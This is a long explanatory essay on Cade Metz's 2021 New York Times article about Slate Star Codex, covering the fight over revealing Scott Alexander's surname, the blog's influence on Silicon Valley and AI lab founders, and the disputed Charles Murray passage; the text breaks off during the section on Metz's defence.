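# "Silicon Valley's Safe Space": Cade Metz's 2021 New York Times article on Slate Star Codex and the rationalists

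## The blog, its readers and the dispute over the author's name

The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", by its technology reporter Cade Metz, on 13 February 2021. The article is about Slate Star Codex, a blog by a California psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander, and its community of readers. Metz linked the blog to powerful people in Silicon Valley, to worries about dangerous artificial intelligence, and to contentious views on race, gender and politics. Alexander and many of his readers replied that the article misled by how it chose and arranged facts, while Metz and several commentators defended it. The dispute had begun eight months before publication, over whether the Times should print Alexander's surname.

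Alexander opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013. His pseudonym, "Scott Alexander", is his real first and middle names without his surname. He wrote long essays on science, medicine, philosophy, politics and AI, and had published 1,557 posts by the time he took the blog down. He told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that the blog got roughly 20,000 visits a day and that posts got between 100 and 1,000 comments.

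Many of these readers were rationalists, members of a community that tries to reason with fewer errors, often by treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. The community grew up around the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and then around LessWrong, an offshoot led by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander posted on LessWrong before he started his own blog. The community was centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the technology industry that Metz covered.

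The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend of Alexander's, knew Metz from the reporter's coverage of Google's quantum computing and trusted him. In his June 2020 blog post *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson recalled that he had spent a couple of hours on the phone answering Metz's questions and had assured nervous rationalists that Metz meant well.

### From the first interviews to publication

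Metz was interviewing rationalists by the start of June 2020. A commenter under Aaronson's post noted that the blogger Jacob Falkovich dated his own interview to 1 June. In February 2021, Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he learned of the planned article in "early 2020", but in June 2020 he had said he talked to Metz only the week before, and the other accounts also point to June.

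Alexander (2020) reported that Metz had promised a "mostly positive piece" about a gathering place for people in tech whose members had been ahead of the curve on parts of the coronavirus pandemic. In March, Alexander had reviewed the medical literature on face masks and concluded, against official advice at the time, that they probably helped the general public. The published article left out the early warnings. The interview never took place. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that he opened by asking whether the article would include his real name, and that the two got no further. Metz consulted his editor, then told Alexander that the article could not run without the name and apologised. Alexander added that he believed him.

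Alexander then deleted the blog. Most accounts date this to 23 June 2020, though the Free Beacon dates it to the evening before. He replaced the blog with a single post that explained his decision and asked readers to write politely to the Times. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* quotes him as reasoning that "if there's no blog, there's no story", or at least that any story would now have to discuss the paper's treatment of bloggers. Alexander later counted 513,000 readers for the post.

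Supporters organised a petition asking the Times to respect the pseudonym. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Peter Singer signed it, and Alexander later put the total at 7,500 signatures. Readers cancelled their subscriptions to the Times. Metz later wrote in his article that he and his editor woke to a torrent of online abuse, and that readers of the blog had shared his address and telephone number on Twitter. The Times would not discuss an unpublished story. Its spokeswoman, Eileen Murphy, told the media reporter Matthew Keys only that in covering influential figures the paper aims to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can" (Keys, 2020, *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity*). According to The Daily Beast, staff from the paper's technology and product teams asked on an internal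 message board why the Times was "doxxing" a blogger. Several colleagues objected to the word, which they reserved for revealing someone's identity to encourage harassment.

On 9 July The New Yorker published a long article about the dispute by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who treated it as part of a wider conflict between Silicon Valley and the press. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog, wrote in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* that the article was "reasonably fair", was critical mostly of the overreaction in Silicon Valley, and did not give Alexander's real name. The magazine had therefore covered Alexander, partly critically, without the name that Metz's editor considered indispensable. Alexander put the old posts back online that month with comments switched off.

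In September, Alexander still had no word from the Times. In an update on the SSC Podcast (2020), he wrote that strangers were now posting his surname all over Twitter to harass him, and that his own protest had probably helped to spread it. He called staying anonymous "a losing battle". He and his employer had agreed that he would gradually leave. He was considering a private practice where he could focus on medication and avoid the kinds of psychotherapy he thought hardest to reconcile with being a public figure.

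On 21 January 2021 Alexander opened a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. He signed the first post with his full name, Scott Siskind. He believed that the Times had dropped the article and wrote that he had "no remaining beef with them". The article appeared twenty-three days later, and he accused the paper of retaliation.

### Metz's argument

Metz explained the decision to publish Alexander's surname in a March 2024 conversation with a rationalist blogger who signs as ZMD, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. ZMD asked what public interest there had been in revealing the name. Metz answered that the question of naming arises only for people important enough to write about, and that Alexander's influence made him one. He said a newspaper withholds facts about such a person only for a really good reason, such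 as that he is in a war zone or otherwise in real danger. Alexander's main objection was that publication would breach the ethics of his profession. Metz called this "his issue, not mine", because Alexander had chosen to be a very popular blogger while working as a psychiatrist. Metz added that he had found the name in less than five minutes, and that a newspaper that leaves out what is obvious "ceases to serve its purpose".

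The blog's influence is hard to deny, especially for Alexander's admirers. Aaronson had compared the loss of the blog to John Stuart Mill or Mark Twain burning their collected works. Metz said that Alexander's importance became "super clear" once he deleted the blog, though this is slightly awkward evidence because the decision to name him had set off the uproar. Metz could also point to OpenAI's later mention of Slate Star Codex in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

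The blog's influence was a reason to write about it, but printing the author's surname required a further justification, which commenters under ZMD's interview debated. One pointed out that a journalist can write about Charlie Sheen's effect on the film industry without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez. Another answered that a newspaper article about an anonymous man is close to nonsense, and that every British paper he had read would either give the full name or drop the story. A third reversed the usual worry about patients, arguing that they struggle to judge the quality of therapy and may have a legitimate interest in knowing what their psychiatrist writes. This is the best reason in the comments for connecting the two identities, but Metz did not offer it, and he had set out to write about a blog, not a medical practice.

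Alexander objected to the premise more generally. In January 2021 he wrote that few people set out to become influential; they keep a blog, a few people read it, and then more do. He argued that if the attention of a famous investor such as Paul Graham is enough to remove a writer's protection from being named, nobody who writes online is safe. Journalists had reminded him that reporters have a long tradition of trying to unmask figures like Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, but he thought Nakamoto should keep his anonymity too.

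### Did the Times have such a rule?

In June 2020 Metz told Alexander that using real names was policy and that he could not change it. By 2024 he was describing the decision to use Alexander's real name as a judgement reached after "countless discussions". A rule that left no room for choice would have made Alexander's reasons irrelevant, but if editors weighed them, one can ask whether they weighed them well.

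The published guidance favours the second account. Jasper Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, noted that the Times's strict rules, tightened in 2016, make anonymity "a last resort" but are aimed mainly at unnamed people commenting on somebody else's affairs, not at the central subject of a story. Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, wrote in 2017 that "no set of guidelines can cover every situation" (quoted by Keys) and that editors try to balance fairness and privacy against telling readers what they know. He listed people worried about their safety among the hard cases. Four Times journalists later contacted Alexander to explain the standards, and each gave him a different explanation.

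The Times had not always insisted on real names. In the closest precedent, a February 2020 profile of the left-wing podcast "Chapo Trap House", it referred to one of the hosts by the pseudonym Virgil Texas. The Washington Free Beacon collected other examples. The Timesquoted a pseudonymous baseball analyst, Tom Tango, in 2017, and it granted anonymity to an Apple executive in 2018 "for privacy reasons" and to a woman in 2015 because she had always wanted to be an anonymous source. A Slate Star Codex commenter who went by "bean" wrote that Metz had readily agreed to use that pseudonym in his story about the blog.

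Some of these precedents are stronger than others. The Apple executive and the anonymous woman were sources, and bean would have been a minor voice. Virgil Texas, like Alexander, was someone the article was about. The Times explained that Virgil Texas lived and worked under that pseudonym. Alexander's situation was different because he saw patients under his legal name, but this made printing his surname more harmful, since it would connect his blog to his work with patients. Aaronson and others also cited the street artist Banksy, but he is a weaker example because, as one of Aaronson's commenters pointed out, the Times had reported on a scientific attempt to identify him in 2016. Together, the precedents largely undermine the claim that the paper left people unnamed only when they were in danger.

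As early as 2020, the blog 200 Proof Liberals argued for a middle position in which editors decide case by case whether a name matters enough to the story to justify the harm of publishing it, rather than hiding behind a policy or giving the people they write about a veto.

### Patients and safety

Alexander gave two reasons for keeping his name secret in the deletion post, which The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger, Causing Him To Shutter His Website* quotes at length. One concerned his work. Psychiatrists try to keep patients from knowing much about them, and he doubted that his own patients, who ranged from "far-left anarchists to far-right gun nuts," could all deal with him normally after reading his politics. He also feared that his clinic would let him go and leave hundreds of patients in need of a new doctor.

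He explained the theory of therapy behind this more fully in January. The therapist is supposed to be a blank slate onto which patients can project a distant father or an abusive partner. One of his teachers permanently removed a photograph of the teacher's own children from his office after a patient asked about it. Aaronson opposed printing the name but was not persuaded by this argument. He asked whether the world did not already have enough psychiatrists who are ciphers to their patients, and what Freud or Jung would have thought of such a "vow of boringness". He suggested that some patients might seek out a doctor because of his essays. One reader replied in the comments that Alexander already had patients who had not chosen him for that reason.

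That reply also counts against Metz's phrase "his issue, not mine". Alexander admitted that he had accepted a risk by blogging, but part of the predicted harm would have fallen on his patients, who had not accepted it. It is uncertain how large that harm would have been. Alexander did leave his job, but only after a protest that brought him far more attention than a friendly article might have, and he reported that people had been calling his employer to get him dismissed.

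His other reason was safety. He reported death threats, a bounty on an anti-psychiatry forum for damaging information about him, and blog readers who rang his workplace pretending to be dissatisfied patients. Someone in the blog's community had also been the target of "swatting", a false emergency call that sends armed police to a person's door. Danger was the only ground Metz accepted, and the claim of danger depended heavily on Alexander's word. Jackson made this point at the time. He saw no obvious need for the name, but said that admirers were trusting a man they felt they knew, while everyone else had only Alexander's side of the story.

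### A findable name and a printed one

Nobody seriously disputes that Alexander's surname was easy to discover. Jackson needed about thirty minutes and guessed that many people would need five. The magazine Reason, in an article on media gatekeeping that calls Metz's article a "hit piece", faults the Times for inconsistency but grants that a Google search already revealed the name. Alexander had published academic papers under his full name and had once blogged under it.

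But Metz's five-minute search went from the blog to the surname, while patients and employers would start from the surname. With them in mind, Alexander had left old material online under his real name so that a casual search would turn up that instead of Slate Star Codex. It is less clear whether this worked. Two of Aaronson's commenters tried it and disagreed about whether a search for the full name led straight to the blog. A third noted that patients would type "Dr" and a surname, leaving out the middle name that made the connection obvious. A Times article giving his name would have linked it to the blog in every later search.

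Metz's argument also has an internal problem. If any curious reader can find the name in five minutes, leaving it out deprives those readers of very little, while printing it mostly informs people who were not looking. The remaining reason to print it is the paper's credibility, since readers may think less of a newspaper that withholds something they can look up. That concern is fair, but a sentence explaining the pseudonym, like the one about Virgil Texas, would have met most of it.

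### "Still Alive" and Wilkinson's defence

In *Still Alive*, his first post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dismissed the conspiracy theories about the article's origin, explaining that a reader had told a Times reporter the blog would make a good story. He apologised for giving the paper so little warning that his threat to delete the blog must have felt like "a bizarre ultimatum", and for sending hundreds or thousands of emails to a single editor's work inbox. He admitted that his security had been terrible. He also wrote that his anonymity let him "feel safe and comfortable" but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive", and that the threats against him were nothing out of the ordinary.

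He also explained why he had cared so much. In the early 2010s, when he blogged under his own name, an interviewer for a psychiatry post found the blog and asked whether it made him unprofessional. He got no training place that year and nearly gave up on medicine. The next year, after deleting the old blog and adopting a pseudonym, he was hired. He called the resulting fear a phobia.

Judged on his own evidence, Alexander's case does not meet Metz's standard, but he rejected that standard. He thought the Times assumed it had a right to name him and made him prove he was a perfect victim to get an exemption, when the paper should have had to show why the public needed his name. He compared this to requiring a man who is about to be kicked to produce a doctor's note showing that the kick would do permanent damage. Better evidence about death threats would not have resolved the disagreement,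 because it was about who had the burden of proof.

The fullest reply came from Will Wilkinson, a political writer who had known the rationalist scene since its beginnings. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* lists him among those who weighed in on the newspaper's side. Wilkinson held that a man's name is plainly relevant to a story about him. He argued that Metz had tried to write an ordinary article under his paper's rules as he understood them, had done nothing an outsider would consider a provocation, and that all the extraordinary behaviour came from the other side. He also thought "doxxing" the wrong word for publishing a true and easily available fact without malice, when Alexander himself had conceded that there was no malice at the outset. *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that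 the plan to publish the name was lawful and that "doxxing" has no clear definition, but says it is still worth asking when naming a pseudonymous writer is right.

Unlike Metz, Wilkinson argued that people who sign their opinions have to answer for them, and that this pressure makes them consider others. Anonymity, he said, removes that pressure and lets bigotry and disinformation spread. He allowed exceptions for vulnerable minorities, victims of abuse and people living under tyranny, and admitted that he did not know exactly what a newspaper's rule should be. He also argued that a true right to anonymity would require censorship, because someone would have to stop people from revealing what they know.

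The argument from censorship is weaker than it seems. Alexander called pseudonymity a "basic right", but he was asking the Times to leave out his name, which editors can choose to do without being censored. The argument from accountability is stronger, though it applies better to an unknown heckler than to a writer who had built a reputation under one pen name over seven years and whose commenters often told him he was wrong.

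## What the article said about Silicon Valley and AI

Metz cited the blog's influence to justify naming Alexander, and influence is also the article's main theme. He called Slate Star Codex "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and wrote that this psyche deserves attention because the decisions of tech companies and their leaders eventually affect millions of people. The economics writer Noah Smith quoted these and several other lines in his newsletter Noahpinion (2021).

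As evidence, Metz cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham, the founder of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had endorsed it. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, read it, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter. Metz discussed these readers alongside the blog's most contentious content. He wrote that its voices included "white supremacists and neo-fascists", linked Alexander to Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and presented rationalism as a route towards far-right views.

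Metz wrote that many people in Silicon Valley believe everyone has a right to speak anonymously online. Aaronson replied in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) that most of the billions of people who have used the internet expect the same.

### Srinivasan's email to Yarvin

Metz also reported private emails about neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement also called the Dark Enlightenment. In 2013 the news site TechCrunch published an article on links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley. Balaji Srinivasan, a venture capitalist who was for a time a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, discussed the article with Curtis Yarvin, one of the movement's leading writers. Srinivasan said they could not let that kind of story gain traction. If things got hot, he suggested, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter".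 The audience would publish the reporter's private details and send hostile coverage to the reporter's advertisers, friends and contacts.

Boing Boing's writer, who quotes the passage, took Metz to imply that another investor, Peter Thiel, took part in the discussion and disagreed with the idea. The writer thought Metz had buried the real news, which was the email. The writer considered the article's broad thesis, that tech titans have close ties to the far right, a serious one, but said Metz had advanced it through a "wild and tenuous frame story" centred on Slate Star Codex.

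That criticism is fair. The email is good evidence that Srinivasan, a powerful investor, was on familiar terms with Yarvin and was willing to consider having journalists harassed. But Alexander neither wrote nor received it, and nothing in it suggests that Srinivasan got the idea or came to know Yarvin by reading Alexander's blog.

### Three kinds of influence

Calling the blog influential can mean that powerful people read it, that it changed what they believed or did, or that it shaped the technology industry as a whole. Metz's evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

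Nobody seriously disputed that powerful people read Slate Star Codex. The examples vary in strength. An endorsement from Altman or Graham means more than a follow on Twitter, and Smith guessed that Collison treated the blog as one of many sources of interesting information. Even so, the list of readers would justify an article.

It is harder to establish whether the blog changed anyone's mind, because people often read what they already agree with. Smith said it might have influenced a significant number of prominent people in tech, but he wanted much more evidence. He knew quite a few venture capitalists and had never heard one use the blog's jargon.

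Some of the better evidence available in 2021 concerned charity, which Metz mentioned only briefly. He described effective altruism, a movement that many rationalists joined, as an effort to remake charity by calculating how many people a donation would benefit. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that effective altruism was the most radical part of rationalist politics and that the article missed it. Effective altruists ask people in rich countries to give much more and to send the money where it does the most measurable good, which usually rules out their own church, their local arts organisation and most causes at home. Alexander promoted a pledge to give at least ten per cent of one's income. In a 2017 survey by Rethink Charity, Slate Star Codex ranked fourth among the ways effective altruists had first heard of the movement.

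Yglesias also saw rationalist thinking in Open Philanthropy's method of choosing causes by their importance, their tractability and how much other donors neglect them. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were giving away their fortune through Open Philanthropy. Yglesias also doubted it was a coincidence that Collison and Graham, both on Metz's list, had helped to fund Fast Grants, which gave quick funding to Covid-19 researchers. The link is plausible, though many people outside the rationalist community are also impatient with slow science funding. If he is right, the blog and its community influenced how some rich people gave away their money, but the money went to malaria nets and research grants, which have little to do with the views on race and gender that Metz emphasised.

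### Did it shape the industry?

Smith mainly disputed the claim about Silicon Valley as a whole. He put the number of tech workers in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 387,000. Alexander's 2020 reader survey had drawn about 8,000 responses, slightly more than the number of people who signed the petition to the Times. Smith multiplied the survey figure by four to be generous and assumed that every reader worked in tech locally. On those assumptions, regular readers made up at most 8.3 per cent of the region's tech workers. Only about 40 per cent of respondents worked in computing, which lowers the maximum to about 3.3 per cent.

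He then turned to politics, because he read the article as a story about technologists who had absorbed right-wing ideas. In Crowdpac's 2014 analysis of political donors, online computer services ranked as the third most liberal industry, behind academia and entertainment and ahead of newspapers. In 2020 the internet industry gave 92 per cent of its political donations to Democrats. Surveys of tech founders found them more sceptical of regulation and trade unions than other Democrats, but more liberal than average on social issues and lower on measures of racial resentment.

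These figures are strong evidence that a right-wing blog had not won over the industry by 2020, but weaker evidence about the blog's influence in general. A count of readers gives a junior programmer the same weight as the head of OpenAI, and donations to a party show little about the donor's views on feminism and even less about their views on AI. The blog could have changed how a few dozen executives thought about AI without changing which party they donated to.

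Yglesias summarized the article's argument this way: influential people in Silicon Valley like the blog, the blog contains views on race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. He called this reasoning specious, and it is, though the conclusion is his reading of what Metz implied. He added that the blog's readers had always included people outside tech. Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat read it, and David Brooks had quoted Alexander in the Times itself, so by the same reasoning the blog would also show how opinion columnists think.

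Tanner Greer, who helped to organise the 2020 petition, likewise wrote in The Scholar's Stage that the rationalists had "far, far less influence" in Silicon Valley than the Times suggested. He thought the Times had a motive to exaggerate, because exposing the blog's author and forcing him to choose between psychiatry and blogging was easier to justify if the blog helped to explain the sins of big tech than if it merely had a handful of billionaires among its readers.

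### Yudkowsky and the founders of DeepMind

Metz's passages on AI drew less argument than those on race but have turned out to matter more. He introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky lacked conventional credentials and that a typical Times reader might find him comically self-aggrandising. But, he complained, the article didn't mention that universally recognised experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the movement for AI safety. He thought readers who knew this would have taken away a different message.

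The label is defensible. Smith, who was attacking the article, called Yudkowsky "sort of an A.I researcher", and one of Aaronson's commenters thought he was hard to describe to a mass audience in a sentence or two. The omission is harder to defend, and it hurt Metz's own case. He was trying to show that an obscure community had influenced important people, and an expert had acknowledged that influence.

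The other passage concerns Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Metz wrote that, like the rationalists, they believed AI could turn against humanity, and that they therefore thought hardly anyone else was "prepared to build it in a safe way". Aaronson called this a brilliant way to make a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. He suggested describing Legg and Hassabis instead as voices urging safety amid Silicon Valley's mad rush to invest in AI.

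Aaronson's version is kinder, but it leaves out that Legg and Hassabis were building the technology they feared, partly because they feared it. The founders of OpenAI reasoned similarly. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Metz had identified a way of thinking that helped start two of the leading laboratories, although its resemblance to the rationalists' thinking does not prove that the founders learned it from them.

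Greer had the opposite complaint, that Metz had paid too little attention to the subject. He wrote that if he had wanted to criticise the rationalists, he would have said much less about feminism and much more about how they "continually agitate" for people to donate part of their income to stopping Skynet, the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films. He called this a grift, and thought the project was so absurd, and so far outside the paper's usual narrative, that the Times had not noticed it.

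Greer was right that the money deserved more space, since donations are a concrete sign of what a community takes seriously. But "grift" implies that the fundraisers did not believe what they were saying. Greer offered no evidence of that, and a commenter under his post pointed out that Alexander had defended the idea many times and clearly believed it. Calling the idea absurd also became harder to defend in 2023, when Metz broke the story that Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

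### The blog post in OpenAI's emails

The most direct evidence of the blog's reach among AI leaders came out three years after the article. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024. In its public reply of 5 March, OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had understood from early on that its mission did not require it to give away its most advanced AI, and published an email exchange from 2 January 2016 to support this.

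Someone whose name OpenAI had masked began the exchange by congratulating Musk on landing a rocket and then criticising his plans. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to Slate Star Codex for some of the more obvious arguments, and the link is visible in the transcription that the GitHub user sdan (2024) posted the next day.

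The link led to a post Alexander published on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. Its argument depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, the main worry is who controls the machines, and Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense in that case. He also considered a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes within a month from the intelligence of a cow to building a ring around the sun. He imagined a race between two researchers. Dr Good spends years testing whether an AI is safe, while Dr Amoral does not bother and so works faster. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a head start. "Open-source AI crushes that hope", Alexander wrote, because it would give Dr Amoral the same research. The passage also appears in the Future of Life Institute's repost of the essay, *Should AI Be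 Open*.

Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had summarised the post's argument accurately and concluded that as the company got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

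OpenAI therefore wanted the exchange for Musk's "Yup", and the link to the blog was only part of the conversation that led up to it. A document from the 2026 *Musk v. Altman* trial, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces without the masking, shows that the sender was Demis Hassabis. Hassabis, one of the two men Metz likened to the rationalists, was recommending Alexander's blog to Musk five years before the article.

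Hassabis was a rival of OpenAI and had his own reasons to question its openness. Alexander's post gave him a ready-made argument. OpenAI's founders had set up their lab to oppose Google's, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk had once opened a dinner by asking, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" (AI Chief, *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*).

It is less clear whether the post changed OpenAI's policy. Its founders had reservations about openness before Alexander wrote about it. In June 2015 Altman proposed an ongoing discussion about which work to open-source and which to withhold. In November, four weeks before the post, he told Musk that the company's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The post seems to have prompted Sutskever to spell out a position that the founders already partly held.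 Even so, a document shows the heads of two rival laboratories arguing over the post, which is rare for a blog post.

### From commentator to forecaster

Since then Alexander has become more directly involved in the debate about AI. In 2025 he and others, including the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop between 2025 and 2027. In one of its two endings, developers press ahead and humanity dies. In the other, they slow down and humanity survives.

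Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to the rationalists. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky, said she found the scenario hard to take seriously because she could not see why a delay of only a few years would decide whether humanity survived. Alexander's part in the project shows that he now writes about AI as a participant, but it does not by itself show how much influence he has, and people in his circle do not automatically agree with him.

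In March 2026 the writer Sam Kriss described Alexander in *Harper's Magazine* as "a titanic figure" among rationalists, with regular reader meetups in about two hundred cities. Kriss also wrote that Alexander's fans include "some extremely powerful figures in Silicon Valley". According to Kriss, some of these admirers think Alexander may be the only thinker of our time whom anyone will remember in a thousand years. The portrait is deliberately extravagant, but it supports Metz's strongest point, that powerful people read Alexander, and indicates that they still did five years after the article. It adds no support for the claim that Alexander shaped the whole industry.

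### The "techno-religion" article

Metz wrote about the rationalists again on 4 August 2025 in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", an article about Lighthaven, the community's campus, and its Secular Solstice celebration. He focused less on the blog than on the community's beliefs about AI. He wrote that the tech industry was reckoning with the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I.", whether or not they were right. In the audio commentary, he said there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain and called the prediction "an argument based on faith".

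Eight days later the blogger Zack M. Davis (ZMD) challenged Metz on both phrases. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis (2025) argued that "near-religious" was editorialising, because the sentence would have been perfectly informative without it. Metz answered that he was writing for people with no experience of the industry, and that members of the community made the same comparison, often in stronger terms. Davis had made it himself at seventeen, when he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia resembled religious stories of salvation but were more plausible.

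Davis responded to the word "faith" by pointing out that the people in question had written hundreds of thousands of words setting out their reasons. "That's an argument," Metz replied. He said that nobody knew how to get from existing systems to ones that could destroy humanity, and that readers needed to understand that gap. Davis mentioned the evaluation group METR, which had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz countered that the same group had published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and that trend lines sometimes stop. He also called these trends logarithmic, not exponential, although doubling every seven months is exponential growth.

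This exchange undercuts the phrase Metz was defending. He answered a claim about data with other data and with doubts about extrapolation, so he was treating it as an empirical argument. An argument from evidence is not an act of faith even if it is weak, as it was reasonable to think this one was in August 2025. When Davis asked whether Hinton's estimate of the danger, which was above 50 per cent, undermined the religious story, Metz replied that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him. Davis accepted that and said it showed there were informed people on both sides, which was why he objected to Metz describing only one side as relying on faith.

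"Near-religious" is easier to defend, at least as a description of the community. One commenter under the interview noted that many Times readers are religious and need not take the word as an insult. It could just mean that the concerns are about the end of the world and make heavy moral demands. Davis later granted that a group whose members debate the meaning of its founding texts resembles a religion in that respect. He and Taylor said the difference was in how the beliefs are justified, since rationalist texts use reasoning and experiment to support their claims, and outsiders are invited to check them.

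### Metz's book

Metz was also writing a book about the community. In emails and a recorded conversation published as Davis (2025), Davis described the book's subject as an obscure internet ideology that had been "a driving force in the shadows" behind the people who built DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This claim is more ambitious than the 2021 article's, and more promising because it concerns the founders of a few companies rather than the psyche of a whole industry.

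Metz had told Davis that he could predict how people would act from "their proximity to that ideology". When Davis asked in October 2025 what exactly he was seeing, Metz said only that it was a different way of looking at the world. He also complained that people throughout the community deny belonging to it. His example was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was among the first few dozen people to sign an effective altruist giving pledge and now says he is not an effective altruist. Such denials make influence harder to trace, though someone who signed a pledge may also have changed his mind.

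Davis urged Metz to explain why the ideas had persuaded people. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had promised immortality and superintelligence in terms that fit the "techno-religion" label much better, yet it was Yudkowsky who had inspired a movement. Davis thought this was because Yudkowsky's writing on probability and evidence seemed credible to people already fluent in science and technology. A book that treated the community only as a sect would miss this. Metz was still working on the manuscript when they spoke that October. Davis said he hoped the book would include this side of the story because it had not been showing up in the Times, and Metz replied, "The book is different."

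## The Charles Murray passage and other disputed lines

The article's most disputed lines are two sentences about Charles Murray, the political scientist who wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994) with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Murray in one post, and described Murray's book only as suggesting a link between race and IQ. In the second, he wrote that Alexander had "pointed out" in another post Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

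A reader will naturally conclude that Alexander shares this belief, although Metz never wrote that. In his statement on the article, Alexander compared this sort of truthfulness to a well-known joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a girl arrives in a strange land, kills the first person she meets, and joins three strangers to kill again.

Judging the passage means asking whether its sentences are true as written, whether the two posts are evidence for what readers conclude from them, and whether that conclusion is true anyway. Much of the argument since 2021 has come from people who answered one of these questions and assumed their answer settled the others.

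### What the two posts contained

The sentences are true as written. Alexander did side with Murray in a May 2016 post, and he conceded that he had at another time noted Murray's offensive views on race. The description of Murray is arguably too blunt. Even *Why Is Charles Murray Odious?*, a hostile 2017 essay in Current Affairs, grants that Murray does not claim that genes must explain the whole gap in test scores between Black and white Americans. But Metz was reporting how Alexander had described Murray.

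In the 2016 post, which was about poverty, Alexander sorted opinions into four quadrants and wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of in his own quadrant. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income. The paragraph on Murray does not mention race.

Metz left out what Alexander and Murray agreed about. He tells readers in that sentence only that Murray linked race and IQ, so they will assume that this was the point of agreement. If Metz had written that Alexander agreed with Murray about a basic income, the sentence would have been just as true, and the next one would have seemed irrelevant. The other post reports Murray's belief, which a person can do without sharing it, so neither post is evidence of what Alexander thinks about race and intelligence.

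Jonathan Korman, one of Alexander's harshest critics, quotes the 2016 paragraph in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), along with a remark from another post that Alexander's "impression of Murray is positive". Korman grants that neither post directly supports Murray's racism, but complains that anyone who takes Murray seriously at all has shown catastrophically bad judgement.

Alexander called the position he shared with Murray "unrelated". It does not concern race, but it does concern heredity. In the same paragraph he wrote that neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which suggests that heredity explains some of them, and he guessed that Murray was not too hopeful about the truck driver's children either. Heredity and class are also themes of *The Bell Curve*. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2012) summarised the book as saying that the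 poor have low IQ, and thought it complemented Murray's other books on poverty.

Alexander returned to the subject that June in *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016). He discussed a finding that the heritability of intelligence differs between rich and poor people in the United States but not in Europe, and took it as a sign that American poverty can lower a person's IQ. This made him slightly more hopeful about relieving extreme poverty, and he still thought the best way was to give people money. His only mention of race was that the study had not traced the result to America's greater racial diversity.

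Aaronson was more exact than Alexander, writing that the positions Alexander shared with Murray were "unrelated to race" and naming one of them, "hereditarian leftism". Alexander had adopted that label in 2017, calling the label "as close to a useful self-identifier" as he was likely to get, when he linked to an article arguing that genes help to explain differences in people's achievements but do not make anyone inferior. That article limited its claim to people of similar ancestry, so a person can accept it without taking a view about gaps between races.

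### Metz's defence

When ZMD called the passage a sleazy attempt at guilt by association in 2024, Metz agreed that a writer can cite someone on one subject without sharing all his views, but said that "what I wrote was true" and that people were free to interpret it as they liked. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed "those areas" and were "dancing around" them in print and elsewhere, and that a lot of reporting went into the story, not all of which was published.

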